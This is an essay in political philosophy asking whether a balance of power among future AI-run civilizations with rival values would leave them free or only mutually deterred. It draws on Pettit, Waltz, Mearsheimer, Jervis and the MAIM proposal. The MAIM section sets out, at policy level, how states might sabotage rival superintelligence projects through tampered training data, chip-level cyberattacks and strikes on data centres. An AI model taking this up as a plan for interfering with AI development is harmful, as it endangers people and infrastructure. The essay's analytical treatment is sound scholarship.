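# Balance of Power among Civilizations with Rival Values: Freedom from Domination or Mutual Deterrence

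## The question and the ideas it rests on

A balance of power exists when no actor can overpower all the others. Historians and theorists of international politics mostly study it among states. In the long-term future, it could also arise on a far larger scale, among civilizations that have different values and are each run or aided by superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human), with none strong enough to conquer the rest. Such an order might stay peaceful for a very long time, but its members would not necessarily be free.

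Two bodies of thought, republicanism and realism, bear on this question. Republicanism here means a philosophical tradition, unrelated to any modern party, that runs from ancient Rome through Machiavelli to the English and American revolutionaries. Its present-day followers hold that people are free when they live at nobody's mercy. Realism is a family of theories of international politics in which states, having no ruler above them, rely on their own strength and restrain one another largely through fear. Some republicans would see a stable balance as independence, while others think that only shared institutions could make the parties free. A realist is more likely to see several parties that would attack if they did not fear the consequences.

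### Three civilizations

Suppose civilizations A, B and C hold 120, 100 and 80 units of resources. Resources are anything a civilization can turn into strength, such as energy, industry or computing. A wants as many happy minds as possible to exist, B wants worlds left untouched, and C wants everyone to observe one religion.

These aims extend beyond each civilization's own borders. A sees every planet that B keeps empty as wasted room for billions of happy minds, and C sees every mind that A creates outside the faith as one more unbeliever. Each civilization therefore always has a reason to want some of what the others hold.

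Yet nobody attacks. If strength simply adds up, A's 120 units are well short of the 180 that B and C hold together, and B and C are each even further from overpowering their two rivals. A's 120 units might be enough to defeat C's 80 if B stayed out, depending on how much harder it is to take a world than to hold one.

Two descriptions fit these facts. In the first, each civilization runs its own affairs and answers to no one, which is roughly what people mean when they call a country free. In the second, B's worlds stay empty only because A has calculated that it would lose more than it gained by seizing them, and A will seize them as soon as that changes. The peace looks the same from outside in both cases, but the descriptions differ on what B can count on and whether B must keep adjusting its conduct to A's calculations.

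### Domination and the kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the standard definition of domination in *Republicanism* (1997). As Wood (2015) reports it in *Republican International Relations*, one party dominates another when it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that are the other's to make.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts more than force as interference. One party can interfere with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. If B means to leave a planet alone, A could land settlers there, cut off B's trade for as long as the planet stays empty, or give B false surveys so that B guards the wrong planet. A can dominate B without doing any of this, because having the power is enough. On Pettit's account, A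 must know it has this power but B need not, so a weapon that A has built in secret already makes B less free.

Wood, following Pettit, calls interference arbitrary when it depends only on the judgement of the party interfering and nothing forces that party to track the interests of those affected. The third condition limits the charge of domination to particular choices. An employer may dominate the staff at work but have no power over them at home. Similarly, C might dominate B's choices about fuel by controlling the only route B uses to ship it, but have no power over B's planets.

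Republicans use the case of the kindly master to explain why the mere capacity to interfere matters. This master lets his slave do as he likes, never whips him and rarely gives him orders. If freedom were just the absence of interference, the slave would be largely free. He would even become freer as he learned to read his master's moods and stay on his good side, an implication that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry draws out and many readers find absurd. But the slave acts by permission, which the master can withdraw tomorrow. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares such a master to a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them at will. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

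The argument also applies to whole peoples. Joseph Priestley, writing in 1769, thought the American colonies unfree although Britain governed them lightly, because a power that could make them pay one penny could also make them pay their last. Wood describes a small republic beside a much stronger neighbour. If only the neighbour's own disposition restrains it, the small republic is dominated, however friendly the neighbour is. Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, likewise wants peoples, as corporate bodies, to be free from domination by other states and by international agencies or multinational companies. He also demands that each state not dominate its own members. This is a separate requirement, since C might be entirely safe from A and B while forcing its religion on its own population. The question about A, B and C concerns only how they relate to one another, though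 Pettit accepts in his 2026 paper that the domination of a collective matters because of what it does to the individuals inside it.

Suppose instead that A has 250 units, B and C have 25 each, and A has a firm policy of leaving small neighbours alone. Republicans would readily say that A is a kindly master and that B and C are unfree. The original case is harder to judge because A's restraint there is partly due to the 180 units that B and C hold between them.

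### From "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled"

Pettit's later work replaces the word "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, a critique of Pettit, traces the change by comparing the 1997 book with *On the People's Terms* (2012). According to the Stanford entry on republicanism, Pettit changed the word for clarity, and his view did not really change. The old word had invited the misreading that only unjust or wicked interference takes freedom away, and Pettit's 2026 paper still guards against it. He uses "arbitrary power" descriptively, to mean unchecked power.

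In the newer wording, from *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019), someone is free in a choice to the extent that no other agent has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in it voluntarily. Lovett and Pettit acknowledge that republicans disagree about what counts as control. Some say the person exposed to the power must control it, directly or indirectly. Others accept control by third parties who make common cause with that person, or by well-designed laws. For B, these forms of control would be its own means of resisting A, an ally's readiness to help, and a legal order above all three civilizations.

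Republicans do agree that the protection has to be robust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) entry describes this as perhaps their central insight. We must be safe even if others strongly want to interfere, not only while they happen to leave us alone. So B is not free if it is safe only while A has no interest in B's planets.

Lovett and Pettit concede that total protection is impossible, so they set a threshold using what Pettit calls the eyeball test. People have enough protection when they can look others in the eye, with no reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. Below that threshold, domination comes in degrees, which depend partly on how much the interferer would lose by interfering. In his 2024 paper Pettit describes the dominating party as able to interfere "with little or no difficulty or danger", and in 2016 he made interference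 without loss or opposition the limiting case. An attack that would bring A heavy losses is some way from that limit. The definition doesn't fix how heavy those losses must be before A's power stops counting as domination.

Power can also be fleeting. In his 2024 paper, Pettit counts a mugger's momentary advantage as a form of control but distinguishes it from control that rests on a lasting inequality. A similar difference would hold between the advantage A has when one of its fleets happens to pass an unguarded outpost of C's and a permanent superiority in ships. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* uses the point to challenge the definition of domination as a capacity to interfere. It argues that this definition is either far too broad to pick out domination as a social reality or reverts to a worry about actual interference.

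Philosophers also disagree about whether domination requires unequal power, and some include inequality in the definition. MacRae's *Does domination require unequal power?* describes a tempting argument that the choice of definition hardly matters. If two parties can interfere with each other equally, each can threaten to retaliate, so it is hard to see how either's power could be arbitrary. On this argument, credible retaliation would give A and B a form of control over each other's power, and a realist could accept all the same facts and call it deterrence.

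### Three senses of "balance of power"

Scholars have counted as many as nine meanings of "balance of power", three of which matter here. Arguments about it often go wrong because people have different meanings in mind.

"Balance of power" can mean a distribution of power, such as 120, 100 and 80, in which no one can overpower everyone else. It can also mean a policy. B follows a balancing policy if it sends aid to C whenever A grows, and would aid A if C became the threat. In a third sense, it means a claimed tendency for systems of independent powers to keep returning to rough balance, perhaps without anyone intending it.

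Any of these can exist without the others. Suppose A grows to 160 units while B shrinks to 80 and C to 60. Power is no longer evenly distributed, since B and C together have only 140 units. They may still be pursuing the policy, but with less and less success. The claimed tendency is for the system to return to balance, but whether it exists is disputed even for states on Earth, where no coalition formed to match the United States after the Cold War. From here on, "balance of power" means the distribution unless otherwise stated.

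### Punishment and denial

A balance can restrain an attacker in two ways. One is deterrence by punishment, which means threatening to make the attacker suffer for attacking. B might place missiles within reach of A's most crowded worlds and announce that it will launch them if A takes even one of B's planets. The missiles would not stop A from taking the planet, but A would then suffer losses it presumably wants to avoid.

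Deterrence by denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed. C might fortify its planets so heavily that an invader would run out of ships before destroying all the forts. Wood finds an early version of the idea in Andrew Fletcher, who thought that a government with forts in its mountain passes could defend itself well and yet be "altogether unfit for conquest". Wood doubts that modern defences are so harmless. Tanks and aircraft are mobile, cyber-defence skills are equally useful for attack, and a country that feels safe behind fixed defences can send its mobile forces abroad with less worry about home.

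The difference bears on Pettit's first condition, the capacity to interfere. Good enough forts would take away A's capacity to interfere with C, at least by invasion, whereas B's missiles leave that capacity intact but expose A to retaliation if it uses it. On Wood's reading of the republican ideal, an assured penalty can be enough to prevent domination, because it forces the stronger party to take the weaker one's interests into account. Others would say that A still has the power to interfere, even if it would be penalized for using it.

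### Two routes to non-domination

In his 1997 book, Pettit distinguishes two ways of ending domination, and Wood applies both to states. The first is reciprocal power, which means making the two sides' resources more equal until the weaker can defend itself against any interference by the stronger. For example, A, B and C might move to 100 units each, although their shares need not be equal as long as C has enough to defend itself.

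The second is constitutional provision, in which a common authority, controlled by its members, protects each of them from interference by the rest. The three civilizations might set up a court with its own fleet and give each member the right to contest the court's decisions. Wood argues that only this route could free states from domination by one another, and in his view it leads to a global state.

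### Why expect several civilizations?

The example assumes that several civilizations last and that their values stay different. The philosopher William MacAskill gives reasons to take both assumptions seriously in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

Values have drifted in the past partly because rulers die, their successors want other things, and institutions stray from their founders' purposes. Advanced AI could weaken each of these causes. A country could train an AI to understand and enforce its constitution, put it in charge of the police and armed forces, keep copies in several places, and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions had not strayed. Leaders might live indefinitely, or design successors who share their outlook. If A, B and C each did this, they could still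 be pursuing happy minds, untouched worlds and one religion millions of years from now. The first division of space among them might also largely last, if star systems turn out to be much easier to hold than to take. Some neighbours might not come from Earth. MacAskill estimates about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos if all life here died out.

The same essay contains the main reason to doubt that a balance among rivals would last. MacAskill expects one country or coalition to become far more powerful than all the others. Once AI speeds up AI research, capability could grow faster and faster, so that even a small early lead soon became decisive, and the leader would probably then act to make its position permanent. On that forecast, a lasting balance is possible but not the most likely outcome.

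## The view that roughly equal power is enough for freedom

If three civilizations did settle into a lasting balance, a republican could hold that they were already free and had no need of a court or a common government. The case for this starts from a remark in Pettit's *Republicanism*. Reciprocal power succeeds, in the words that Wood quotes from the book, when people "can defend themselves effectively against any interference that another can wield". If they can all do that, none of them lives at another's mercy. Written out in full, the argument runs:

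1. One party dominates another only if it can interfere at will in choices that are the other's to make.
2. Nobody can interfere at will with a party that can effectively defend itself against anything they might do.
3. Where power is even enough, every party can defend itself in this way against every other.
4. So where power is even enough, nobody dominates anybody.

Premise 1 comes from Pettit's definition of domination and premise 2 is nearly a truism, so whether the argument succeeds depends mostly on premise 3. A balance of power does not by itself make premise 3 true, since A might still be able to overpower C alone.

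C's 80 units can hold off A's 120 only if an attacker needs more than 1.5 times the defender's strength to win. To hold off A and B together, with 220 units, that ratio would have to be more than 2.75. If each had 100 units, any defensive advantage would be enough against one attacker, and a ratio above two would be enough against two. But a large defensive advantage does more for C than equality does. If attackers needed ten times the defender's strength, C would be safe from A's 120 units with only 13 of its own. "Roughly equal power" is therefore a loose name for this position, because C's safety comes from being able to defend itself, and equality matters only as far as it helps with that.

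Pettit's phrase "any interference" covers much more than invasion, so C would also have to be able to withstand blockades, sabotage and deception.

### Blocking an attack or retaliating

Premise 3 has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, every party can block an attack (deterrence by denial). In the weak version, some can only retaliate (deterrence by punishment). Pettit refers to effective defence, which fits the strong version, while Wood's view that an assured penalty can be enough is closer to the weak one.

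The argument above needs the strong version, because forts could remove A's capacity to invade but retaliation would not. The argument would work with the weak version only with the added premise that a capacity nobody can use without heavy loss is not a capacity to interfere at will.

Pettit gives this premise some support. He denies that power over others is a fixed sum that people can only divide more or less fairly. If X has one kind of power over Y, and Y has another kind over X, each can punish the other for interfering. Neither can then interfere with impunity, so neither dominates. But Pettit also counts credible threats as interference, so two parties that restrain each other by threats seem to be interfering with each other constantly. Philosophers dispute whether retaliation amounts to control, but a supporter of the balance doesn't have to show that it does if they can rely on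 each party's ability to block interference.

Another argument for this view does not depend on defenses such as forts. If domination by definition requires unequal power, equals cannot dominate each other, however vulnerable to attack they are. MacRae defends this requirement against the philosopher Andreas Schmidt, who imagines a Wild West in which everyone is a superb shot. Whoever fires first will almost certainly kill, and nobody avenges or prosecutes the death. Schmidt concludes that these people dominate one another even though they have equal power.

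MacRae replies that theorists who accepted this conclusion would have to give up much of what they believe about domination. They associate domination with inferior status, subordination and pressure to ingratiate oneself, none of which seems to fit a town of equals. They also use the concept to identify what is wrong with the kindly master, whose slave is not his equal. And they treat domination as always objectionable, at least on the face of it, which MacRae thinks is harder to maintain if equals can dominate each other. MacRae allows that someone could accept all these revisions without contradiction.

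Even if MacRae is right, the argument gives the balance little support. The gunmen may not be dominated, but any of them can die whenever someone else chooses, and few people would call that freedom. The argument also applies only to equals, and A has 120 units while C has 80, so MacRae's requirement doesn't settle whether A dominates C. Supporters of the balance also can't assume that everyone accepts the requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination, which MacRae quotes, once defined it as an unjust "imbalance of power". Since a revision in September 2025, the entry's basic definition has been "unconstrained, unjust power", which doesn't mention imbalance.

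### Why Pettit prefers a constitution

Pettit himself favours constitutional provision. *Domination and enforcement*, a paper critical of his view, traces this preference to human vulnerability. People of ordinary strength can hurt one another, so if they live together without protective institutions, each depends on the others' decisions not to interfere, however kind they all are. Pettit thinks law can end this dependence without creating a new master, because a properly constrained authority can punish attackers but cannot interfere with anyone at will. In *On the People's Terms* he calls the state "not an institution about which we should be ambivalent".

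This reason may not carry over to civilizations. No armour makes a sleeping person safe from everyone else in the house, but a civilization might be able to make itself nearly impossible to invade. A, B and C could then have the strong version of reciprocal power, which individuals cannot. Pettit also does not insist on a common global authority. In his 2016 paper, he takes a world of separate states as given and leaves open whether the republican ideal would be better satisfied under a world state or with no states at all.

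A supporter of the balance can also question how much a common authority would add. *Domination and enforcement* agrees with James Madison that if men were angels they would need no government. Republicans who disagree think that even angels would dominate one another without a state, since each could still interfere with the rest. The paper replies that a state cannot solve this problem. To improve on the angels' goodwill, a state would have to give people control over potential dominators that did not depend on those dominators' cooperation, and the paper holds that no state can do so. A court with its own fleet, for example, would depend on the officers who command the ships.

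But the paper makes its comparison with an ideal society of well-meaning people, and accepts that real people may need a state to be free. A, B and C, by contrast, would take one another's planets if they safely could. A supporter of the balance can use the argument to say that a court would also be an imperfect guarantee, but it gives no reason to think the balance is just as good.

### Older versions of the idea

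The belief that a balance of power protects liberty is much older than Pettit's theory. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, statesmen defended alliances against the strongest monarchy of the day as a way to save the "liberties of Europe".

David Hume, in the essay "Of the Balance of Power" (1752), traced the policy of balancing power to the ancient world. He quoted the historian Polybius, who praised a king of Syracuse for helping Carthage despite being an ally of Rome. Polybius argued that no state should become so strong that its neighbours cannot defend their rights against it, and Hume called this the aim of modern politics. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, in *The Law of Nations* (1758), described Europe as a kind of republic whose independent members joined to maintain order and liberty. He defined the balance as an arrangement in which no state can dominate the others completely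 and dictate laws to them.

Both writers were close to the republican idea, since they worried about what a very strong state could do, whatever it was doing at the time. But they expected states to protect one another through alliances. Syracuse could not have held off Rome alone, and was safe because Carthage survived.

Andrew Fletcher, a Scottish politician who opposed the 1707 union with England, came closer to the strong version with his mountain forts. According to Wood, the forts are attractive partly because each state could defend itself without anyone redrawing borders.

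The political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis argued in *Realism and the balance of power* (2008), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, that the balance of power is a liberal idea and not a realist one. By a balance she means that when every state pursues its own interest, the result will or should be that no single state dominates. Classical liberals also put power and self-interest at the centre of their theories, so that focus cannot be what makes a theory realist. She uses "realism" only for theories that predict the opposite of a balance, such as those in which one state comes to lead all the rest. Kenneth Waltz developed the best-known modern theory of balancing, and most scholars call him a realist, but Boucoyannis traces the theory's central idea to Scottish thinkers such as Adam Smith.

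If Boucoyannis is right, someone can defend the balance as a protection for liberty without borrowing from realism. But the origin of an idea does not settle whether the parties to a balance are free. Boucoyannis is also an awkward ally for republicans, because she thinks that their balance was a different one, between social orders inside a single state, and that republicanism is not an adequate replacement for liberalism. She sees the belief that institutions can make a difference as the hallmark of liberalism, so a liberal of her kind might well want more than a balance. She also cites Machiavelli's warning that a republic which could stay in balance without expanding would have "the true political way of life", but that human affairs are too unstable for this to last, so republics have to be ready to expand.

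### Wood's objections

Wood rejects reciprocal power among states as self-defeating, because making states equal would require dominating some of them. Someone would have to break up the large ones, and a people deeply attached to its nation would suffer the kind of imposition that republicans oppose. Giving that people a say in the division might help, but Wood points out that this goes beyond reciprocal power. Some states also have so few resources that dividing the others might never make them equal.

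A supporter can answer, without appealing to the far future, that this is an objection to creating a balance by force. A, B and C might have reached 120, 100 and 80 units through their own growth, without anyone dividing them. They also don't need equal shares, and Wood accepts that one could in theory give weak states adequate defences without breaking up the strong.

The case is harder if A keeps growing. If B and C bomb A's new factories to preserve the balance, they interfere with a civilization that has attacked nobody. They could build more forts instead, but they would keep up only if conditions were defence-dominant, meaning that defending something takes far fewer resources than seizing it. Whether distance and advanced technology would create such conditions is an open question. If not, B and C might have to choose between interfering with A and ending up at its mercy.

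Wood has doubts about purely defensive arms because of cyber-attack and because forts would free troops to fight abroad. Wood considers even a small war a grave form of domination, because once soldiers are firing at each other in a village street, nothing forces them to consider the villagers' interests.

Part of this objection has an answer that would work on Earth. Troops who are free to go abroad can conquer little if every neighbour has strong forts as well, though they could still attack whatever lies outside the forts, such as ships in transit or a new outpost. A supporter could concede that A dominates C's choices about those things and still hold that C is free at home, since domination can be limited to particular choices. Cyber-attack is harder to answer. If C is run by an AI and A corrupts it, C could lose everything at once, despite its forts. To rule this out, a supporter has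 to assume that C's software has no flaws A could exploit, or that C can do without any messages from outside. No state today can count on either, so this answer relies on a far future.

Wood's remaining objection is that countries would still have economic leverage over one another even if they were complete military equals. A rich country can threaten a poorer one with an embargo or hold back investment. A country that is home to large corporations can threaten to move their factories elsewhere, and small countries then undercut one another to keep them. (Pettit has made a similar point about European countries that cut corporate taxes to attract investment.) The small countries' leaders learn to be deferential. Wood thinks even a fully self-sufficient country would be open to this kind of pressure and, with no authority above states, would have nobody to complain to.

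Small countries can reduce the pressure today by trading with several partners or agreeing on a minimum tax rate, though an enforceable agreement would start to look like a shared institution. Self-sufficiency is a fuller answer, and Wood seems too quick to dismiss it, because a country that can make everything it wants has little reason to compete for foreign factories. No country can do that now, but a civilization with the energy and raw materials of many star systems, and with machines that could build almost anything, might be able to. An embargo by A would then deprive C of some luxuries and some of A's inventions, but nothing C depended on.

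Even so, B's values would give A another kind of leverage. B wants worlds left untouched everywhere, including in A's territory. A could threaten to strip a thousand of its own worlds bare unless B gave up a planet on the border. B's forts and self-sufficiency would not protect it, because A would do all the damage in its own territory. The threat would still count as interference for Pettit, because it would attach a penalty to B's choice. B could firmly commit to ignoring such threats, but A might carry one out. B could also threaten something that A cares about, but B's freedom would then depend on retaliation, which is the weak version of reciprocal power.

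## The view that a balance of power is only mutual deterrence

B could answer A's threats with threats of its own, and a realist would say that every balance of power is only this exchange of threats. Forts and alliances may deter A, but they don't lead it to respect anyone's independence.

Robert Keohane, in *Realism, Neorealism and the Study of World Politics* (1986), traces three realist assumptions back to the Greek historian Thucydides: that states are the main actors, that they seek power as an end in itself or as a means to other ends, and that they behave rationally enough for outsiders to understand their actions. An analyst who works from these assumptions asks which rivals could do harm, alone or together, and pays little attention to what they announce. If B reasons this way, it will watch A's shipyards closely and almost disregard A's promise to leave the empty worlds alone.

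### Hobbes's gladiators and Kant's sparrow

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argued that people with no common authority over them are in a state of war even when nobody is fighting. He compared war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. In chapter 13 he gave kings as one real example of this condition. They face one another like gladiators, with weapons pointed and eyes fixed, by which he meant the forts, guns and spies along their borders, and he called this "a posture of war". A, B and C are already at war by his standard.

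Hobbes also saw equality as one cause of conflict. People are so nearly equal in strength and wits that each can hope to get what he wants, and two who want the same thing become enemies. Each then has a reason to strike first, since waiting gives the other the chance. This is nearly the reverse of the argument that evenly matched parties are safe from one another. But Hobbes was thinking of people so vulnerable that the weakest could kill the strongest, by a trick or with help from others. His reasoning applies much less to a civilization that can hold off any attack. He also thought the standoff among kings did less harm than one among individuals, because subjects could keep working behind the frontier. He never called for a common sovereign to rule over the kings.

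Immanuel Kant was harsher in *On the Common Saying* (1793). He wrote that no state is secure for a moment in its independence or its property, that none can ever stop arming, and that these preparations often make peace more oppressive than war. He called the hope that a balance would bring Europe lasting peace "a mere fantasy", and compared it to a house in Jonathan Swift whose builder followed the laws of equilibrium so perfectly that it collapsed when a sparrow landed on it. A century of strong industrial growth in A or a civil war in C could upset the balance among A, B and C in the same way.

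Unlike the realists, Kant wanted public law backed by enough force that every state would have to submit to it. But he also feared that a single world state would become a despotism. Two years later, in *Perpetual Peace*, he preferred a peace based on balance and vigorous competition to one based on despotism, which he called the graveyard of freedom. He rejected the balance as a guarantee of peace but still thought some replacements would be worse.

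### Waltz on why balances form

Kenneth Waltz thought that states maintain balances of power, often without meaning to. His account, in chapter 6 of *Theory of International Politics* (1979), needs only two conditions. The first is anarchy, which here means that there is no authority above the parties and does not imply chaos. The second is that the parties want to survive, whatever else they want.

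The parties cannot rely on anyone to rescue them, so they have to look after themselves, which Waltz calls self-help. Those who do it badly grow weaker or disappear, and the others copy those who do it well. When one party grows strong enough to threaten the rest, they build up their own strength or form alliances. Those who are free to choose tend to join the weaker side, because the stronger side endangers them. Balances therefore tend to form, and to form again after someone upsets them, even if every party would rather be the strongest.

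If A grew to 150 units, B would send weapons to C despite having no liking for C's religion, because B would be next if A absorbed C. B has no other interest in C, including in C's liberty.

Waltz claimed only a tendency toward balance. In a reply to critics that Keohane published in the same volume, he wrote that structures "shape and shove" but do not determine what states do. When Bismarck allied Germany with Austria-Hungary in 1879, Waltz's theory implied that other great powers would form an alliance in response. France and Russia did so only in 1894, four years after Bismarck left office. Other scholars doubt that the tendency is strong. Daniel Nexon, in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), concluded from four books on the subject that the stronger versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence.

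The mechanism isn't peculiar to modern states. Waltz pointed out that many kinds of political unit have balanced against one another, from ancient China and India to the city states of Greece and Italy. The mechanism doesn't require rival values either. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Relevance of Realism*, a summary of his later work, reports his view that the spread of democracy doesn't change the anarchy among states, so a state still "cannot be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy". In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz also held that nuclear arms had changed how states provide for their security, but that states still had to provide it themselves. On this theory, A, B and C would watch one another warily even if all three wanted happy minds.

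Civilizations are less certain to want to survive than states are. If A cares about happy minds, and about itself only as their maker, it might let a stronger civilization absorb it in return for a believable promise to create more happy minds. The number of civilizations would also have troubled Waltz. He thought that a system with two great powers was the most stable kind, and that among three, two can easily gang up on the third and divide the spoils.

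Waltz admitted that self-help was unsafe. He thought that states, like people, are less secure the freer they are, and concluded: "If freedom is wanted, insecurity must be accepted." An authority strong enough to protect states could also command them, and they would struggle to control it. In his reply to critics he said that he distrusted hegemonic power in anyone's hands because it is so easily misused, and he traced this preference to Kant and the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr. By freedom he meant independence, which a state has when it takes orders from nobody. Pettit could not accept this trade-off between freedom and security as Waltz stated it, since if B is insecure because A can attack it at will, B is to that extent unfree.

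### Mearsheimer on why great powers want more

John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), starts from nearly the same premises as Waltz but concludes that great powers keep seeking more power. Both assume anarchy and states that want to survive. Mearsheimer adds that great powers always have some means of hurting one another, act rationally, and cannot be certain of one another's intentions. Waltz thought that sensible states stop once they have enough power, since too much frightens other states into combining against them. Mearsheimer replies that no state can tell how much is enough, because one that is secure today may face a stronger or more hostile neighbour in twenty years. He argues that the best protection is to be far stronger than any rival, so great powers look for chances to reach that position and act when they expect to gain more than they lose.

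On Waltz's account, A might be content with 120 units. On Mearsheimer's, A and its two rivals are each looking for a way to reach 200, so the balance is only the point where their efforts cancel out.

Mearsheimer's argument depends heavily on states' uncertainty about each other's intentions. It would work differently among civilizations whose AI systems keep their values fixed, because B might know exactly what A will want in a thousand years. But this knowledge would hardly reassure B, since A will still want to fill B's empty planets.

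### The security dilemma

Fear can produce conflict even between parties that want nothing from each other. Robert Jervis gave the standard analysis in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978): many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. If A builds warships to guard its trade, B sees ships that could carry out an invasion and builds its own, which leaves both poorer and neither safer.

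Suppose A and B are each content with what they have, and each can arm or hold back. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each civilization does best if both hold back from arming. But whoever holds back while the other arms gets the worst result, so each has to guess what the other will do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if *p* is above one half. So two civilizations that don't want to dominate each other would still both arm if each thought the other slightly more likely to arm than not.

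Jervis identified two conditions that make the dilemma mild. One is that defending is easier than attacking. Being unarmed when the other side arms is then less disastrous. If the payoff for being caught unarmed rises from 1 to 1.8, A does better by holding back whenever *p* is above one sixth. If attacking is so easy that this payoff falls to −7, *p* has to be above nine tenths.

The other condition is that preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack. C can then build forts without alarming anyone, and a neighbour that builds troopships reveals its intent to attack. Jervis thought that states that want only security have little trouble staying at peace when both conditions hold, but that even they can drift into war when neither does.

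But A, B and C are not content with what they have. Suppose arming while B is unarmed gives A a payoff of 5 instead of 3. A then does better by arming, whatever B does. If the same is true of B, the table is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if neither had armed. Reassurance won't solve this, because each side's fear of the other is justified. An advantage for defenders would still help, because if B's worlds are very hard to take, A gains little by arming alone and the 5 falls back towards 3.

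### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The closest present-day proposal concerns the years before anyone has superintelligence. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, published it in March 2025 in a report on national security, *Superintelligence Strategy*. The report begins much as Waltz does, with states that build up their strength out of necessity and not from a desire for dominance.

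A state that alone possessed superintelligence might be able to do as it liked with the others, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everybody. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that rivals would sabotage a state's superintelligence project before either could happen and that, since everyone can foresee this, no state would dare to bid openly for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which any nuclear attack would have brought a devastating reply.

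The sabotage could escalate. Spies would first find out what a rival was building. Insiders might then tamper with the training data, or hackers might quietly make the chips fail more often. If that did not work, a state could openly attack the cooling systems or electricity supply, then fire missiles at the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Most of these steps are deterrence by denial, because they would stop the project from succeeding. Only the threats against other targets are plainly deterrence by punishment.

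A state could try to shield its project by building underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states reach understandings against fortifying data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences for fear of upsetting the balance that discouraged a first strike. They also want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, put large data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes and accept inspections. AI systems might one day carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was breaking the rules.

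MAIM is nearly the opposite of Fletcher's mountain forts, which were meant to keep others out. It works only if each state can sabotage projects in its rivals' territory, including those that have not yet harmed anyone, and the proposed understandings would preserve that ability. On Pettit's definition, the states would be keeping their capacity to interfere with one another to prevent something worse.

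In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an early 2026 essay for the research organisation RAND, Michael Mazarr doubts that such a standoff would be stable. Some of his objections come from an earlier piece, in which he and two colleagues argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. Hendrycks and colleagues need not accept this, since they expect cyberattacks and insiders to make missile strikes unnecessary.

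Quiet sabotage is hard to distinguish from bad luck because training runs are unpredictable. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, count this unpredictability as an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover. But a state that attributes sabotage to bad luck does not learn that continuing is dangerous, and one that mistakes bad luck for sabotage may retaliate against an innocent rival. Hendrycks and colleagues want every state's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, which would help states recognize sabotage but might also make them more likely to blame a rival for bad luck.

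Mazarr also sees no obvious point at which a rival's progress would justify an attack, and doubts that spies could reliably detect one. With each side watching the other for signs of a breakthrough, the outcome could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". States would also have a reason to hurry, because one that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to block the attack. Mazarr does not accept the comparison with the Cold War either. Peace held then because neither side could expect to escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on a permanent readiness to strike first.

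Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM as the default situation of rivals that can sabotage each other's AI projects, not as a policy that states could simply decline. They think it needs no treaty, and that the measures they propose would make it less dangerous. In particular, the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, which would make it easier to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. Their argument is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM would create the danger, but it doesn't show that inspections would settle which projects count as dangerous.

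Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, and avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would hide, scatter and harden their AI systems so that an attack could achieve little. He therefore recommends the kind of fortification that states would forgo under MAIM.

In early 2026, much of the dispute was about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI systems doing AI research on their own could compress a decade of progress into a year. Mazarr expects many small, uneven steps, none of which would put one state completely ahead. He thought neither Washington nor Beijing was then behaving as though a decisive moment was near. He concedes that a sudden threshold, or even a widespread belief in one, could tempt states to attack.

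If Mazarr is right about the pace, a balance might survive the arrival of superintelligence without standing threats of sabotage. If he is wrong, something like MAIM might be the only way to keep one state from pulling ahead of all the others. Even then, it would be a poor model for a permanent order, because the standoff it describes is not meant to last for decades, while A, B and C would have to keep theirs going for as long as their values differ.

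### Fear and liberty

Realists deny that the parties to a balance are safe and that restraint has to come from respect. (Hedley Bull, a theorist with some sympathy for realism, thought that rival states could share rules and institutions.) Realists can still accept that the parties are free. Hobbes defined liberty as the absence of external impediments to motion, and held that a person can act freely out of fear. A man who throws his goods into the sea because he fears that the ship will sink does so willingly, and could have refused. By the same reasoning, B acts freely when it gives up a border planet for fear of A's fleet. Hobbes called commonwealths free in much this sense, and counted the liberty to invade other peoples as part of their freedom.

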